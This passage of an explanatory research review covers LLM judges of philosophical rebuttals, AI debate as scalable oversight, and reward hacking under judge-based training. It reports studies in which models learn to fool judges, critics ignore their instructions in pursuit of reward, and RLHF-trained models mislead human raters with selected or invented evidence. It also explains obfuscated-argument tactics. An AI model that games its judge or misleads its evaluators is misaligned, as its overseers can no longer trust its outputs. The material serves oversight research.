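The longer training cut the English error by about half, even though it used 262 rebuttals instead of 343. The researchers had set some aside to monitor progress. An error of 0.053 is close to the 0.050 that Opus 4.8 scored in the preliminary test, but the two figures come from different sets of rebuttals, so they don't show that the judges are equally good. The 12-pass result also comes from a single split of the data, and another split might give a smaller improvement.

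By the end of the longer training, the model reproduced the expert's ratings of the training rebuttals almost perfectly (0.98, up from 0.20 after three passes). Since those ratings contain some noise, the model must have memorised part of it. The model still did much better on rebuttals it hadn't seen, although memorising noise often makes a model worse on new material.

### What the trained judge learned

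Most of the improvement came from weak rebuttals. After the standard three passes, the trained judge gave none of the 58 weak model-written rebuttals a score of 0.9 or more, down from 29% before training. The share of weak human-written rebuttals with such scores also fell, from 10% to zero. The judge may simply have become stricter. Before training, it gave the weak model-written rebuttals an average of 0.72, while the average rating in the 2025 version of LMCA was a little over 0.3, so almost any training on such ratings would lower its scores.

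Lowering every score by the same amount can't explain the lower ranking error, though, because it leaves the order unchanged. The judge must have learned to lower some scores more than others. It might have learned to recognise bad arguments, or to recognise the style of language models and give it lower scores.

To test the second possibility, the team had the judge rate rewritten versions of the rebuttals. The trained judge gave them nearly the same scores as the originals and kept its advantage over the untrained model, so it had not just memorised phrases that tend to occur in bad rebuttals. Rewriting also barely changed the untrained model's ratings, which counts against the idea that particular wording had misled it.

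The Mandarin translations change the surface of the text even more. After three training passes, the trained judge did worse on them than the untrained model in two of the five divisions. The table shows that longer training nearly eliminated the difference between the languages in the one division where the team tried it. The weak results therefore more likely came from stopping training too early than from the judge learning something specific to English.

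Some signs of authorship survive both rewriting and translation. Models often make several general points where a person would make one specific point, and the complaint that a proposal "overlooks the complex realities of library funding" is just as empty in translation. A judge would be right to penalise such emptiness, but one that had learned to mark down any rebuttal organised the way models organise theirs would underrate a good rebuttal written by a model. The most informative check would be to measure the ranking error on pairs in which models wrote both rebuttals, since a judge can't rank those by detecting whether a person or a model wrote them.

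The researchers conclude that models have abilities in conceptual reasoning that ordinary prompting doesn't bring out. A few hundred ratings are hardly enough to teach a model philosophy, so Qwen plausibly already had much of the ability it needed. But the training could also have taught it the raters' rules. The team used the short prompt from the 2025 tests, changed to ask for a digit. That prompt omits most of the guide the experts followed, including the rule that a rebuttal should score near zero if anyone who held the position would already have thought of it. Only the trained judge had examples from which to infer this rule. Giving the untrained model the full guide would show how much of the improvement comes from learning the rules.

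### Imitating mainly one expert

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 rebuttals in LMCA, so a judge trained on the dataset learns mainly to predict how she would rate an argument. Relying on one rater has a practical advantage, because several raters might apply the guide differently, and their conflicting scores could be hard for a model to learn from with only a few hundred examples.

Cooper's ratings reflect more than her personal taste. The other experts, rating independently, came closer to her ratings than GPT-5 did, and nearly all of the large disagreements in the group test shrank after discussion. A judge that imitates her well should therefore usually come closer to the other experts too. An exception is the rebuttal about people without legs, which Cooper rated far lower than three other experts did. A judge that learned her view of such examples would agree more with her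 and less with them.

A trained judge could be more reliable than the first ratings of the expert it imitates. Some of Cooper's first scores were probably slips, as her rechecking for the group test suggested. Slips don't follow a pattern, so a judge that learned only the pattern in her ratings wouldn't repeat them when scoring new rebuttals. But if she consistently overlooks a certain kind of flaw, the judge will learn to overlook it too.

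The test rebuttals can't reveal such a shared blind spot, because their ratings also come mostly from Cooper. A better test would score the trained judge against experts who had no part in making LMCA, especially experts from a different philosophical tradition. If the judge's ratings matched theirs about as closely as Cooper's do, it would have learned something that those experts also recognise as good argument. If its ratings matched Cooper's much more closely than theirs, much of what it had learned would be specific to her.

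## Letting the judge hear both sides

When Claude Opus 4 overrated the objection to Premise 1 of the Aunt Dahlia argument, nobody pointed out that reporting a belief is not the same as endorsing it. *Debate*, the scalable oversight proposal mentioned earlier, can supply such replies. Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018).

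In a typical debate, each model speaks three times. The two either take turns or write at the same time, each seeing only what the other wrote in earlier rounds. A debater wins if the judge picks its answer, so it has a reason to expose its opponent's mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) says debate's core premise is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one contradiction.

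Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Researchers often make the consultant defend the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always believes it will be right 50% of the time. Real advisers may be right much more often, and a judge who always believes an adviser that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time. If debate does better than this kind of consultancy, that shows it is better than advice from an unreliable source, but not that it is better than advice in general.

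### How a judge can check a very long argument

Suppose one model claims that 1,048,576 receipts add up to £20 million and another denies it. The judge doesn't have time to add them all up, but can ask the first model for the total of each half and check that the two totals make £20 million. If the overall claim is false, at least one of the two totals must be false, and the second model picks the half it disputes. The first model then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds, only one receipt is left, and the judge reads it, having done 20 additions.

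Complexity theory, the study of how much work different problems take, makes this idea precise. If a judge has to read a complete proof, the proof must be short enough to read. With two perfect debaters, the judge follows only one path through a much larger argument, so the judge can settle much harder problems. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI model may have a short argument it can follow, but the same argument in steps a person could check may be too long for even the model to write out. The debaters can use the short version as a guide and spell out only the part they disagree about.

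This works only if the second model knows which half is wrong. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that in tests with people as debaters and judges, dishonest debaters could often build arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. These are the *obfuscated arguments* mentioned earlier.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates obfuscation with the factors of large numbers. In a small version, a debater claims that 8,633 is prime and splits this into three claims, that it has no factor from 2 to 30, none from 31 to 60 and none from 61 to 92. If it isn't prime, it must have a factor in one of these ranges. A standard test can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors, so the opponent quickly learns that one of the three claims is false. But to know which one, the opponent has to find the factor 89. That is easy here,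 but if the number had a thousand digits, nobody would have a practical way to do it. The dishonest debater can make the argument without knowing where the error is either.

If the judge requires the opponent to point to the error in a long argument, the dishonest debater who made it will usually win. But if the opponent only has to insist that there is an error somewhere, a dishonest opponent can defeat any long argument, including a correct one.

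The proposed remedy is to have the opponent estimate how likely each smaller claim is to be true. With a hundred ranges, the opponent could give each a 99% chance of containing no factor. These estimates are honest, and together they imply that at least one range probably contains a factor. The first debater can't show that any particular estimate is wrong without finding the factor. This result is about idealised debaters, and the experiments below don't test it.

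### Early experiments

Experiments from 2022 to 2024 had mixed results, which depended a lot on what the judge could see. Many used reading-comprehension questions about long texts. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and others found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer such questions. Teams led by Julian Michael (2023) and Akbir Khan (2024) then hid the text from the judges and let the debaters quote from it, and debate beat consultancy. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker models as judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. When the judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate gave little benefit over asking the judge for the answer. So some of debate's early success probably came from giving judges evidence they could not otherwise see.

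### People judging unfamiliar facts

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published five experiments in which 507 people answered questions about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic aircraft. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or haven't managed to build reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which limited an existing market, or that it paid for exploratory research and gave up when the idea seemed unworkable.

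Participants read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then chose between the specific statements again. Each copy wrote three arguments of up to 100 words. The copy that had to defend the false statement about aircraft argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. The numbers of people who changed their minds, which follow from the published percentages, show what debate did:

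| | Began wrong, ended right | Began right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

The consultant led many people to change their answers, but about as often from right to wrong as from wrong to right. People who read a debate, by contrast, were three times as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one. If they had just been guessing again, the two rates would have been about the same.

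The final accuracy of 57.6% is still low. Guessing would give 50% on average, and 92 people guessing at random would score at least 57.6% about 9% of the time. The gain looks large partly because the participants started below chance. About half of them began by believing the false general statement, which made the false specific statement look plausible. Carro and colleagues did not recruit people for their beliefs, but the split was roughly even, and where it was uneven they randomly removed some responses from the larger group. Participants with the false general belief went from 20% to 44% correct, which is still below chance, and the others went from 62% to 70%.

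Another group read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time. This result, too, was not clearly better than guessing, but it may mean that what people learn from a debate carries over to related questions.

### Confidence, voting and discussion

People who were confident after a debate were right more often. Across the debate and discussion experiments, 61.3% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 74% of those given with confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Raising the threshold to 85 barely improved accuracy, to 75%, and only 28% of verdicts met it.

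After consultancy, judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73, more than it did after debate, but their accuracy did not improve. In the detective debates described earlier, where some debaters used manipulative rhetoric, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Anyone who wants to rely on a judge's confidence should first check, on similar questions with known answers, that more confident judges are right more often.

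Carro and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if people had judged in threes. They grouped participants who had read the same debate and counted their votes, either equally or weighted by confidence. For example, if one judge picked A with a confidence of 90 and two picked B with 40 and 45, B would win the equal vote two to one, but A would win the weighted vote 90 to 85.

With equal votes, the groups went from 43.1% correct before the debate to 62.5% after it. With weighted votes, they went from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for people in the study. After the debate, weighting produced only two more correct verdicts than equal votes among the 72 groups. Even with weighted votes, groups in which most members had started with the false general belief were right only 44% of the time, compared with 86% for the other groups.

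Discussion didn't clearly improve accuracy. Some participants read a debate, gave a verdict and then chatted with other participants for 3 to 10 minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. Others discussed the question with two language models, one arguing each side, and their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, though this could be due to chance. The groups may have had little left to discuss, since the debate had already given everyone the main arguments.

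### People with strong opinions

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on a subject people have strong feelings about, Covid-19. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. Two copies of GPT-4o, or a single one acting as consultant, argued over three rounds and cited web pages. The judges could ask questions but couldn't see the sources themselves.

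Over 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Over 448 consultancies, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. With debate, sceptics and people with mainstream views both improved by about 7 points. With consultancy, sceptics improved by 5 points, while people with mainstream views got 7 points worse. Debate's advantage over consultancy was therefore clear only for people with mainstream views.

The consultancy sessions also give some evidence that truth is easier to defend. Judges who started out wrong ended up right 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth, while judges who started out right ended up wrong 51% of the time when the consultant argued for a falsehood. Some of the truth's advantage may have come from the sources, because Rahman and colleagues found it easier to collect web pages supporting it.

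Models may also be more persuasive when they argue for the side they would choose themselves. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports this effect, but the study used subjective questions, and a model that believes something false would have the same advantage.

Rahman and colleagues used the *Brier score* to measure how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy. The score is the average squared difference between a judge's confidence and the result, which counts as 1 if the judge was right and 0 if not, so lower is better. A judge who is 90% confident and wrong scores 0.9² = 0.81, and one who is always 50% confident scores 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, and consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. After a debate, judges scored only slightly better than if they had always answered 50%, but after consultancy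 their confidence was misleading enough that they scored worse than that.

The debate judges had all taken part in the consultancy experiment, and Rahman and colleagues had chosen 51 of the 68 participants for thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. These advantages might explain some of the difference between the two procedures, but they don't obviously explain why the same judges were more accurate after a debate than before it.

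### Models as judges of a debate

Carro and colleagues also showed their debates to language models. The table compares people with some of the models, which had no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People, alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, in threes with weighted votes | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
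| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |

Among these models, only GPT-5.2's gain and the loss by Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's loss was just short of significance. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate is promising when humans judge but doubtful when weaker models do.

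People's accuracy rose more than the models' did, but even the best groups of people were right less often than Claude Sonnet 4 was after its accuracy fell. The models also had less room to improve. GPT-5.2 cut its error rate by more than a third, from 15.1% to 9.6%, while people judging alone cut theirs by just over a quarter, from 58.7% to 42.4%.

The models' high scores don't show that they are good at judging debates either. They had probably learned most of the facts in training, so they could often answer correctly without using the arguments. People did not know the answers and had to rely on what they read. So we can't tell from the table whether people or models benefit more from an argument about something neither knows.

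Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold either the true or the false general belief, to put them in a position more like the participants'. Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further toward its assigned belief. It improved from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with the false belief, improving from 4% to 20%. But the instructions told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a model that stuck to its false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than misjudging the debate.

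Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas based on the age, background and Covid-19 opinions of their human judges. When the debaters knew the persona, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 69.8% without a persona and 70.1% for people. They also tested models, but not people, on claims about climate change. On both subjects, the models were more accurate when a consultant argued for the truth and much less accurate when one argued for a falsehood. Their accuracy was more stable with debate. However, about four out of five climate claims were true, so a judge could score around 80% on them by always answering "true".

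### Panels of models

Models often do badly when they have to agree. Carro and colleagues set up panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. They instructed a majority of the copies to hold the true belief in half the panels and the false belief in the other half. When panels had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49% to 44%. Panels that used simple voting without discussion ended at 54%, and those that used weighted voting ended at 55%, but neither group reliably improved on its starting accuracy.

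The copies tended to go along with the majority, whether or not it was right. In panels that did not have to agree, those in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time and those in the majority 8% of the time. Copies with the true belief started out slightly more confident but gave in more often than copies with the false one (26% against 18%). This is some reason to doubt the premise that truth is easier to defend, but the copies with false beliefs may just have followed their instructions more strictly.

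Mixed panels, made up of different models with different personas, did better. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels from 58% to 64%, and members with the false belief were now the ones who gave in more often. Panels of seven were not reliably more accurate than panels of three. Carro and colleagues changed the models and the personas at the same time, so they can't tell which kind of variety helped.

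### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Carro and colleagues' models could often already answer the questions correctly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used problems that the judge often couldn't solve but a program could check. These were programming tasks and visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out how a grid of coloured cells changes. A model proposed a solution, and another copy of it, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its solution alone. Neither condition required a model to argue for an answer it considered wrong, so the comparison is fairer than one with a consultant that has to defend a wrong answer half the time.

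The results are in points of macro-F1, on a scale of 0 to 100. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The last two columns show how often, in a sample of its correct verdicts, the judge worked something out for itself instead of summarising what it had read.

| Debater, judge | Gain from debate | Judge checks, without critic | Judge checks, with critic |
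|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in the first three pairs. The gain for the larger Qwen pair shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, but was still significant.

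According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checks what it says. It isn't enough for the critic to be better at checking solutions than at producing them. This was true of the debaters in all five pairs, but debate helped in only three. Those three pairs were also the most capable, so with only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't separate the two conditions from general ability.

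Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a success and a failure. One programming task was to build a tree, a branching diagram with a single root, from *n* points. The size of a point's branch is the number of points in it, including the point itself, and the branch sizes have to add up to a given number *s*. The smallest possible sum comes from attaching every other point directly to the root. The root's branch then has size *n* and each of the other *n* − 1 branches has size 1, so the sum is

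n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1

The proposed program rejected only inputs where *s* was smaller than *n*. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and approved the program. When a critic was added, it pointed out the correct minimum and gave an example where the program would fail. The judge then worked through a case with *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, where the smallest possible sum is 5, and rejected the program.

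In the failure, the critic correctly pointed out that a program gave the wrong answer when the input was 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, dismissed the objection without reading the code carefully. It wrote out a table of checks in which the program handled 0 as a special case, but the program had no such special case.

Where debate helped, the judges mainly became better at spotting wrong answers. Their approval rate for incorrect solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected correct ones about as often as before. One reason is that the critics' mistakes were mostly approvals of bad solutions rather than invented objections to good ones, so a judge who followed them rarely rejected good work. Approving fewer wrong answers is useful if the verdicts serve as a training reward, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model to repeat it. Opus 4.5 was a partial exception. It was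 too strict when judging alone, so its largest change was to accept more correct solutions.

Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. When Elasky and colleagues removed them and left only the solution and the critic's opening statement, the judges in the three successful pairs gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time. A judge who has already traced a failing example through a program learns little from hearing the two sides argue about it.

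Rebuttals may matter more for arguments that the judge can't check as directly. In the invented debate on library fines, a judge who stopped reading after Mira's objection to the exemption would have missed Tom's best reply to it.

### From code to contested questions

The studies suggest that hearing both sides helps when one side supplies something the judge lacks but can assess. Kenton and colleagues found that debate can make judges less accurate if they are much weaker than the debaters or are the same model. Carro and colleagues suggest that a moderate gap in ability may be best, because a judge who is far behind the debaters can't evaluate their arguments and one who is equally able learns little from them. Their own results fit this only loosely, because people improved even though they were presumably further behind Claude Opus 4.5 on these topics than most of the models were.

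A critic could plausibly help the judge with the bad objection to the Aunt Dahlia argument by comparing Premise 1 with the statement that Aunt Dahlia believes the Earth is flat. The judge could check this comparison at once, like the failing example for the tree program. A critic seems less likely to help with the rebuttal about people born without legs, since the raters still disagreed about it after hours of discussion.

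A critic can also find a real flaw in the reasoning behind a correct answer. In pilot debates on mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right answer through nonsensical steps. That makes debate a poor way to check final answers in mathematics, but it is less of a problem when the judge is rating the reasoning itself, as with rebuttals.

In these three studies, people and models judged only questions with known answers, because accuracy couldn't be measured otherwise. LMCA would allow a similar test for conceptual questions. Researchers could have a model judge rate each rebuttal twice, once alone and once with a critic's reply, and see whether the reply brings the judge's ratings closer to the experts'. They would need to include replies to good rebuttals as well as bad ones.

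## What happens when a model is trained to win the judge's verdict

The models in those debates argued as well as they could, but they hadn't been trained on the judge's verdicts. Developers want model judges largely for training, where the verdict becomes a reward. A judge that is accurate on ordinary arguments can fail in this role, because training a model to win its verdicts changes the arguments it has to judge.

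### How a good judge becomes a bad reward

The training loop described earlier uses the judge's scores as rewards, so the model learns to write more of the kinds of rebuttals that scored well, including those the judge overrated. In an invented example, 20% of a model's rebuttals are sound at first, 78% are plainly bad, and 2% are bad in a way that always fools the judge. The judge accepts 80% of the sound rebuttals and 5% of the plainly bad ones. Suppose each round of training makes each kind more common in proportion to how often the judge accepts it.

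| Rounds of training | Rebuttals the judge accepts | Rebuttals that are sound | Verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 20% | 90% |
| 2 | 82% | 85% | 70% |
| 10 | 90% | 52% | 41% |
| 20 | 98% | 10% | 8% |

The judge applies the same standard throughout training. At the start, it is right 90% of the time because the rebuttals that fool it are rare. Training first removes the plainly bad rebuttals, which helps a lot, but then replaces the sound ones with unsound ones that the judge never rejects.

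This is *reward hacking*, in which the model raises its score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure. The typical sign is that reward rises while accuracy falls. A developer without an answer key sees only the second column of the table, which looks like steady progress.

Selecting from many candidates has a similar effect even without training. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model write and judge 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems. The programs it rated highest passed the real tests 29% of the time, compared with 27% for programs picked at random. But the gap between how often the model approved the chosen program and how often that program passed grew from 20 to 59 percentage points.

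### A weaker judge and a trained critic

Debate might protect the judge, because a critic has a reason to point out what the judge would otherwise miss. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with fixed weights, as the judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

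The judge had to decide, without an answer key, whether a solution's final answer was correct. It voted eight times on each solution, and the writer's reward was the share of votes in favour. In the version with a critic, the same model also learned to criticise solutions, and the critic's reward was the remainder. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the writer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only for measurement, except in one comparison run where an answer checker replaced the judge.

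| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered a little under half of what the developers lost by using a judge instead of true answers:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

Two points is a small gain, and what happened after accuracy peaked matters more. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, but with one, accuracy levelled off and stayed there. The judge's reliability, measured by the correlation between its verdicts and the true answers, declined steadily without a critic and held up much longer with one. If no answer key exists, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that doesn't require stopping at the right moment is valuable.

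Without a critic, the solutions also came to include text that served only to influence the judge. One such tactic appeared in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the writer still took mathematical shortcuts, but Kenton and colleagues did not find these tactics in its solutions from late in training.

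Some of the difference may come from slower training, which could delay reward hacking by itself. To keep training stable with two roles, the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters, and only about half of each batch trained the writer. The accuracy figures also come from only three runs without a critic, four with a critic, and one with true answers.

### When a reply helps

Kenton and colleagues also let the writer reply to the critic before the judge voted. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, this did not help. They then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its answers to under fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The weakened judge stayed reliable longest with both a critic and a reply, followed by only a critic, then neither. With a critic and a reply, it reached nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge with only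 a critic.

This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that replies rarely matter to a judge that checks the work itself. A judge that can't check it depends more on what the two sides say. The critic often bluffed and invented errors, and the writer answered with accusations and emphatic formatting, but the judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it did without the reply.

Training for reward also led the models to ignore their instructions. In most runs, the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because it got no reward for agreeing. In a separate test, the researchers told the writer to give wrong final answers. It learned to ignore this during training, and its accuracy peaked at a similar level to before.

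The model learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions instead of rating one, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. The researchers had hoped that seeing a correct solution beside a wrong one would help the judge recognize the wrong one. Pairwise comparison is useful for measuring a judge, but it doesn't stop a model from learning to exploit the judge in training.

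### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early experiments without a length limit, the critic's texts grew much longer and it won on almost all problems, because the judge tended to favour long criticism. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, who summarise the work in a post with the same title, report that accuracy then collapsed. If the critic always wins, the writer gets no reward for any solution, right or wrong, so the rewards contain no information about mathematics.

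The critic also has an advantage because it sees the solution first and can tailor its attack, while the writer has to prepare for any attack. The researchers therefore limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and subtracted points for going over. Its private reasoning, which the judge never saw, could be longer. All three limits worked about equally well for accuracy, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

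The 150-word limit keeps the critic from overwhelming the judge, but it can also keep the critic from making a point the judge needs, because some real errors take longer to explain. Two sentences are enough to explain the fault in the objection to Premise 1 of the Aunt Dahlia argument, but they may not be enough for a subtle mistake deep inside a long argument.

In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when that was its only task. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent or too hard to change.

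Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that a critic may exaggerate or even lie, as long as the writer learns to give correct answers, because the critic exists only during training and users get the writer's first answer. They worry more about the critic's surface-level tricks, since these suggest that the judge is still easy to fool.

### Accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse

Wells and others (2026), whose work Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent, ran a similar experiment on mathematics. The writer's accuracy also rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticism, and reward hacking got worse during training.

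These two results are compatible. Suppose a harsh critic gets the judge to reject 90% of correct solutions and 98% of wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are then nearly useless for telling whether a particular solution is right. But a correct solution still gets five times as much reward on average as a wrong one (10% against 2%), so the writer continues to learn mathematics. A developer could accept this if they need only a better writer and don't also want to use the judge's verdicts.

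Kenton and colleagues suggest that the difference is partly due to what each model could do before training. The model in the other study could already solve most of its problems, which they think is why the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues' model had more mathematics left to learn. Neither study shows how a critic and a judge would develop over much longer training, or with the stronger models of late 2026.

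An earlier study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), also found that an opponent makes a difference. Judges became 4 percentage points more accurate when the debaters had trained to win, but training a lone advocate to convince the judge brought no such improvement.

### Stronger judges and panels

A stronger judge or a panel might seem a simpler remedy than a critic. Zhou tested both by training a small model on school mathematics with its own verdicts as the reward. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Other judges then rated the wrong answers from before and after training:

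| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 65% | 91% |
| A larger model of the same family | 57% | 77% |
| Three model families, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

So the model's mistakes had become more plausible to models in general, including ones not used in its training, and the effect was not just a quirk of the model's own judging. When Zhou used the whole panel's verdict as the reward, the model learned to satisfy all three judges at once.

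Having the judge write down its own answer before evaluating the model's cut the share of wrong answers it accepted to 1%, even though it could see the model's answer the whole time. When the judge was only told to recompute the answer and reject the model's if in doubt, it accepted 72%. Writing an answer first works only if the judge can solve the problems, and it made the weakest judge slightly worse on programming tasks. The size of the original effect also depends on the set-up, which deliberately suppressed the model's reasoning. With normal reasoning, the model was right about 84% of the time at the start, and the gap after training was only 9 points.

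This remedy is hard to apply to rebuttals because two sound rebuttals to the library argument may have nothing in common, whereas correct solutions to a school mathematics problem end in the same number. If a judge first writes that the library could exempt poor readers, it can't reject a rebuttal about waiting times just because it makes a different point. Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future work and suggests that the judge could commit to a list of criteria instead of an answer.

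### Where nobody has the true answers

The failure could not be measured on conceptual questions as it was in mathematics. Measuring the writer's accuracy and the judge's reliability requires known correct answers, and without them researchers would see only the reward. For such tasks, Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose using a stronger judge that plays no part in training as a substitute for those answers.

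Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show how this substitute can fail. They treated the model gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores for answers to all kinds of requests. They then trained other models to earn high scores from these judges. When the judges scored without reasoning, the results followed the familiar pattern, with the training judge's scores approaching the maximum and the gold standard's scores eventually falling. Larger judges only delayed this pattern.

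When the model was trained with judges that reasoned before scoring, the gold standard also gave its answers higher scores. The researchers read 100 of these answers and found that the model had stopped doing what users asked. It was instead using the same strategy throughout to mislead judges, including the gold standard. The strategy also worked on a public benchmark with a different judge, where this small model beat the comparison model in about 90% of the creative writing tasks. Warning the gold standard about the strategy in its instructions didn't help.

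A judge's agreement with the gold standard on ordinary answers did not predict what happened when a model was trained against it. Two judges, one that reasoned and one that scored without reasoning, both agreed almost perfectly with the gold standard (a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.9), yet training against them had very different results. A high score on LMCA has the same limitation, since nobody wrote its rebuttals to exploit the judge being tested.

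*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* calls training models against its judge the natural next step and predicts that reward hacking will be a major challenge. The judge learned from a few hundred rated rebuttals, which can't include every kind of bad rebuttal that a model might discover. To detect reward hacking, the LMCA experts could rate fresh samples of the model's rebuttals at intervals during training. If the judge's scores kept rising and the experts' did not, the model would be exploiting the judge.

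Training a model to win the verdict may cause more trouble here than in mathematics, or less. Kenton and colleagues warn that without an objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one. But their judge had to decide whether the final answer was right even when the reasoning was flawed, which could mean solving the problem from scratch. A judge of rebuttals rates only the reasoning, so it can stop once it finds the flaw.

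The accuracy of a political argument can be partly measured, because its factual claims can be checked even if its conclusion can't. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained a model to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. They then had other models generate at least 12 candidates for each reply and send the one predicted to persuade most. With open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The inaccuracy may be a side effect rather than the cause of the persuasion, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

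### Training on human approval

A reward based on people's verdicts has the same weakness if people overrate some wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and argue for their answers. The reward came from models that imitated human ratings. People then had three minutes, with access to the story, to decide whether each answer was right.

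Training led people to approve more of the models' answers, but hardly more of the answers were correct. With one reward model, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%, and with another it rose from 47% to 70%. The trained models defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and with subtle errors about cause and effect. On programming tasks, people accepted more faulty programs from the trained models than from the untrained ones.

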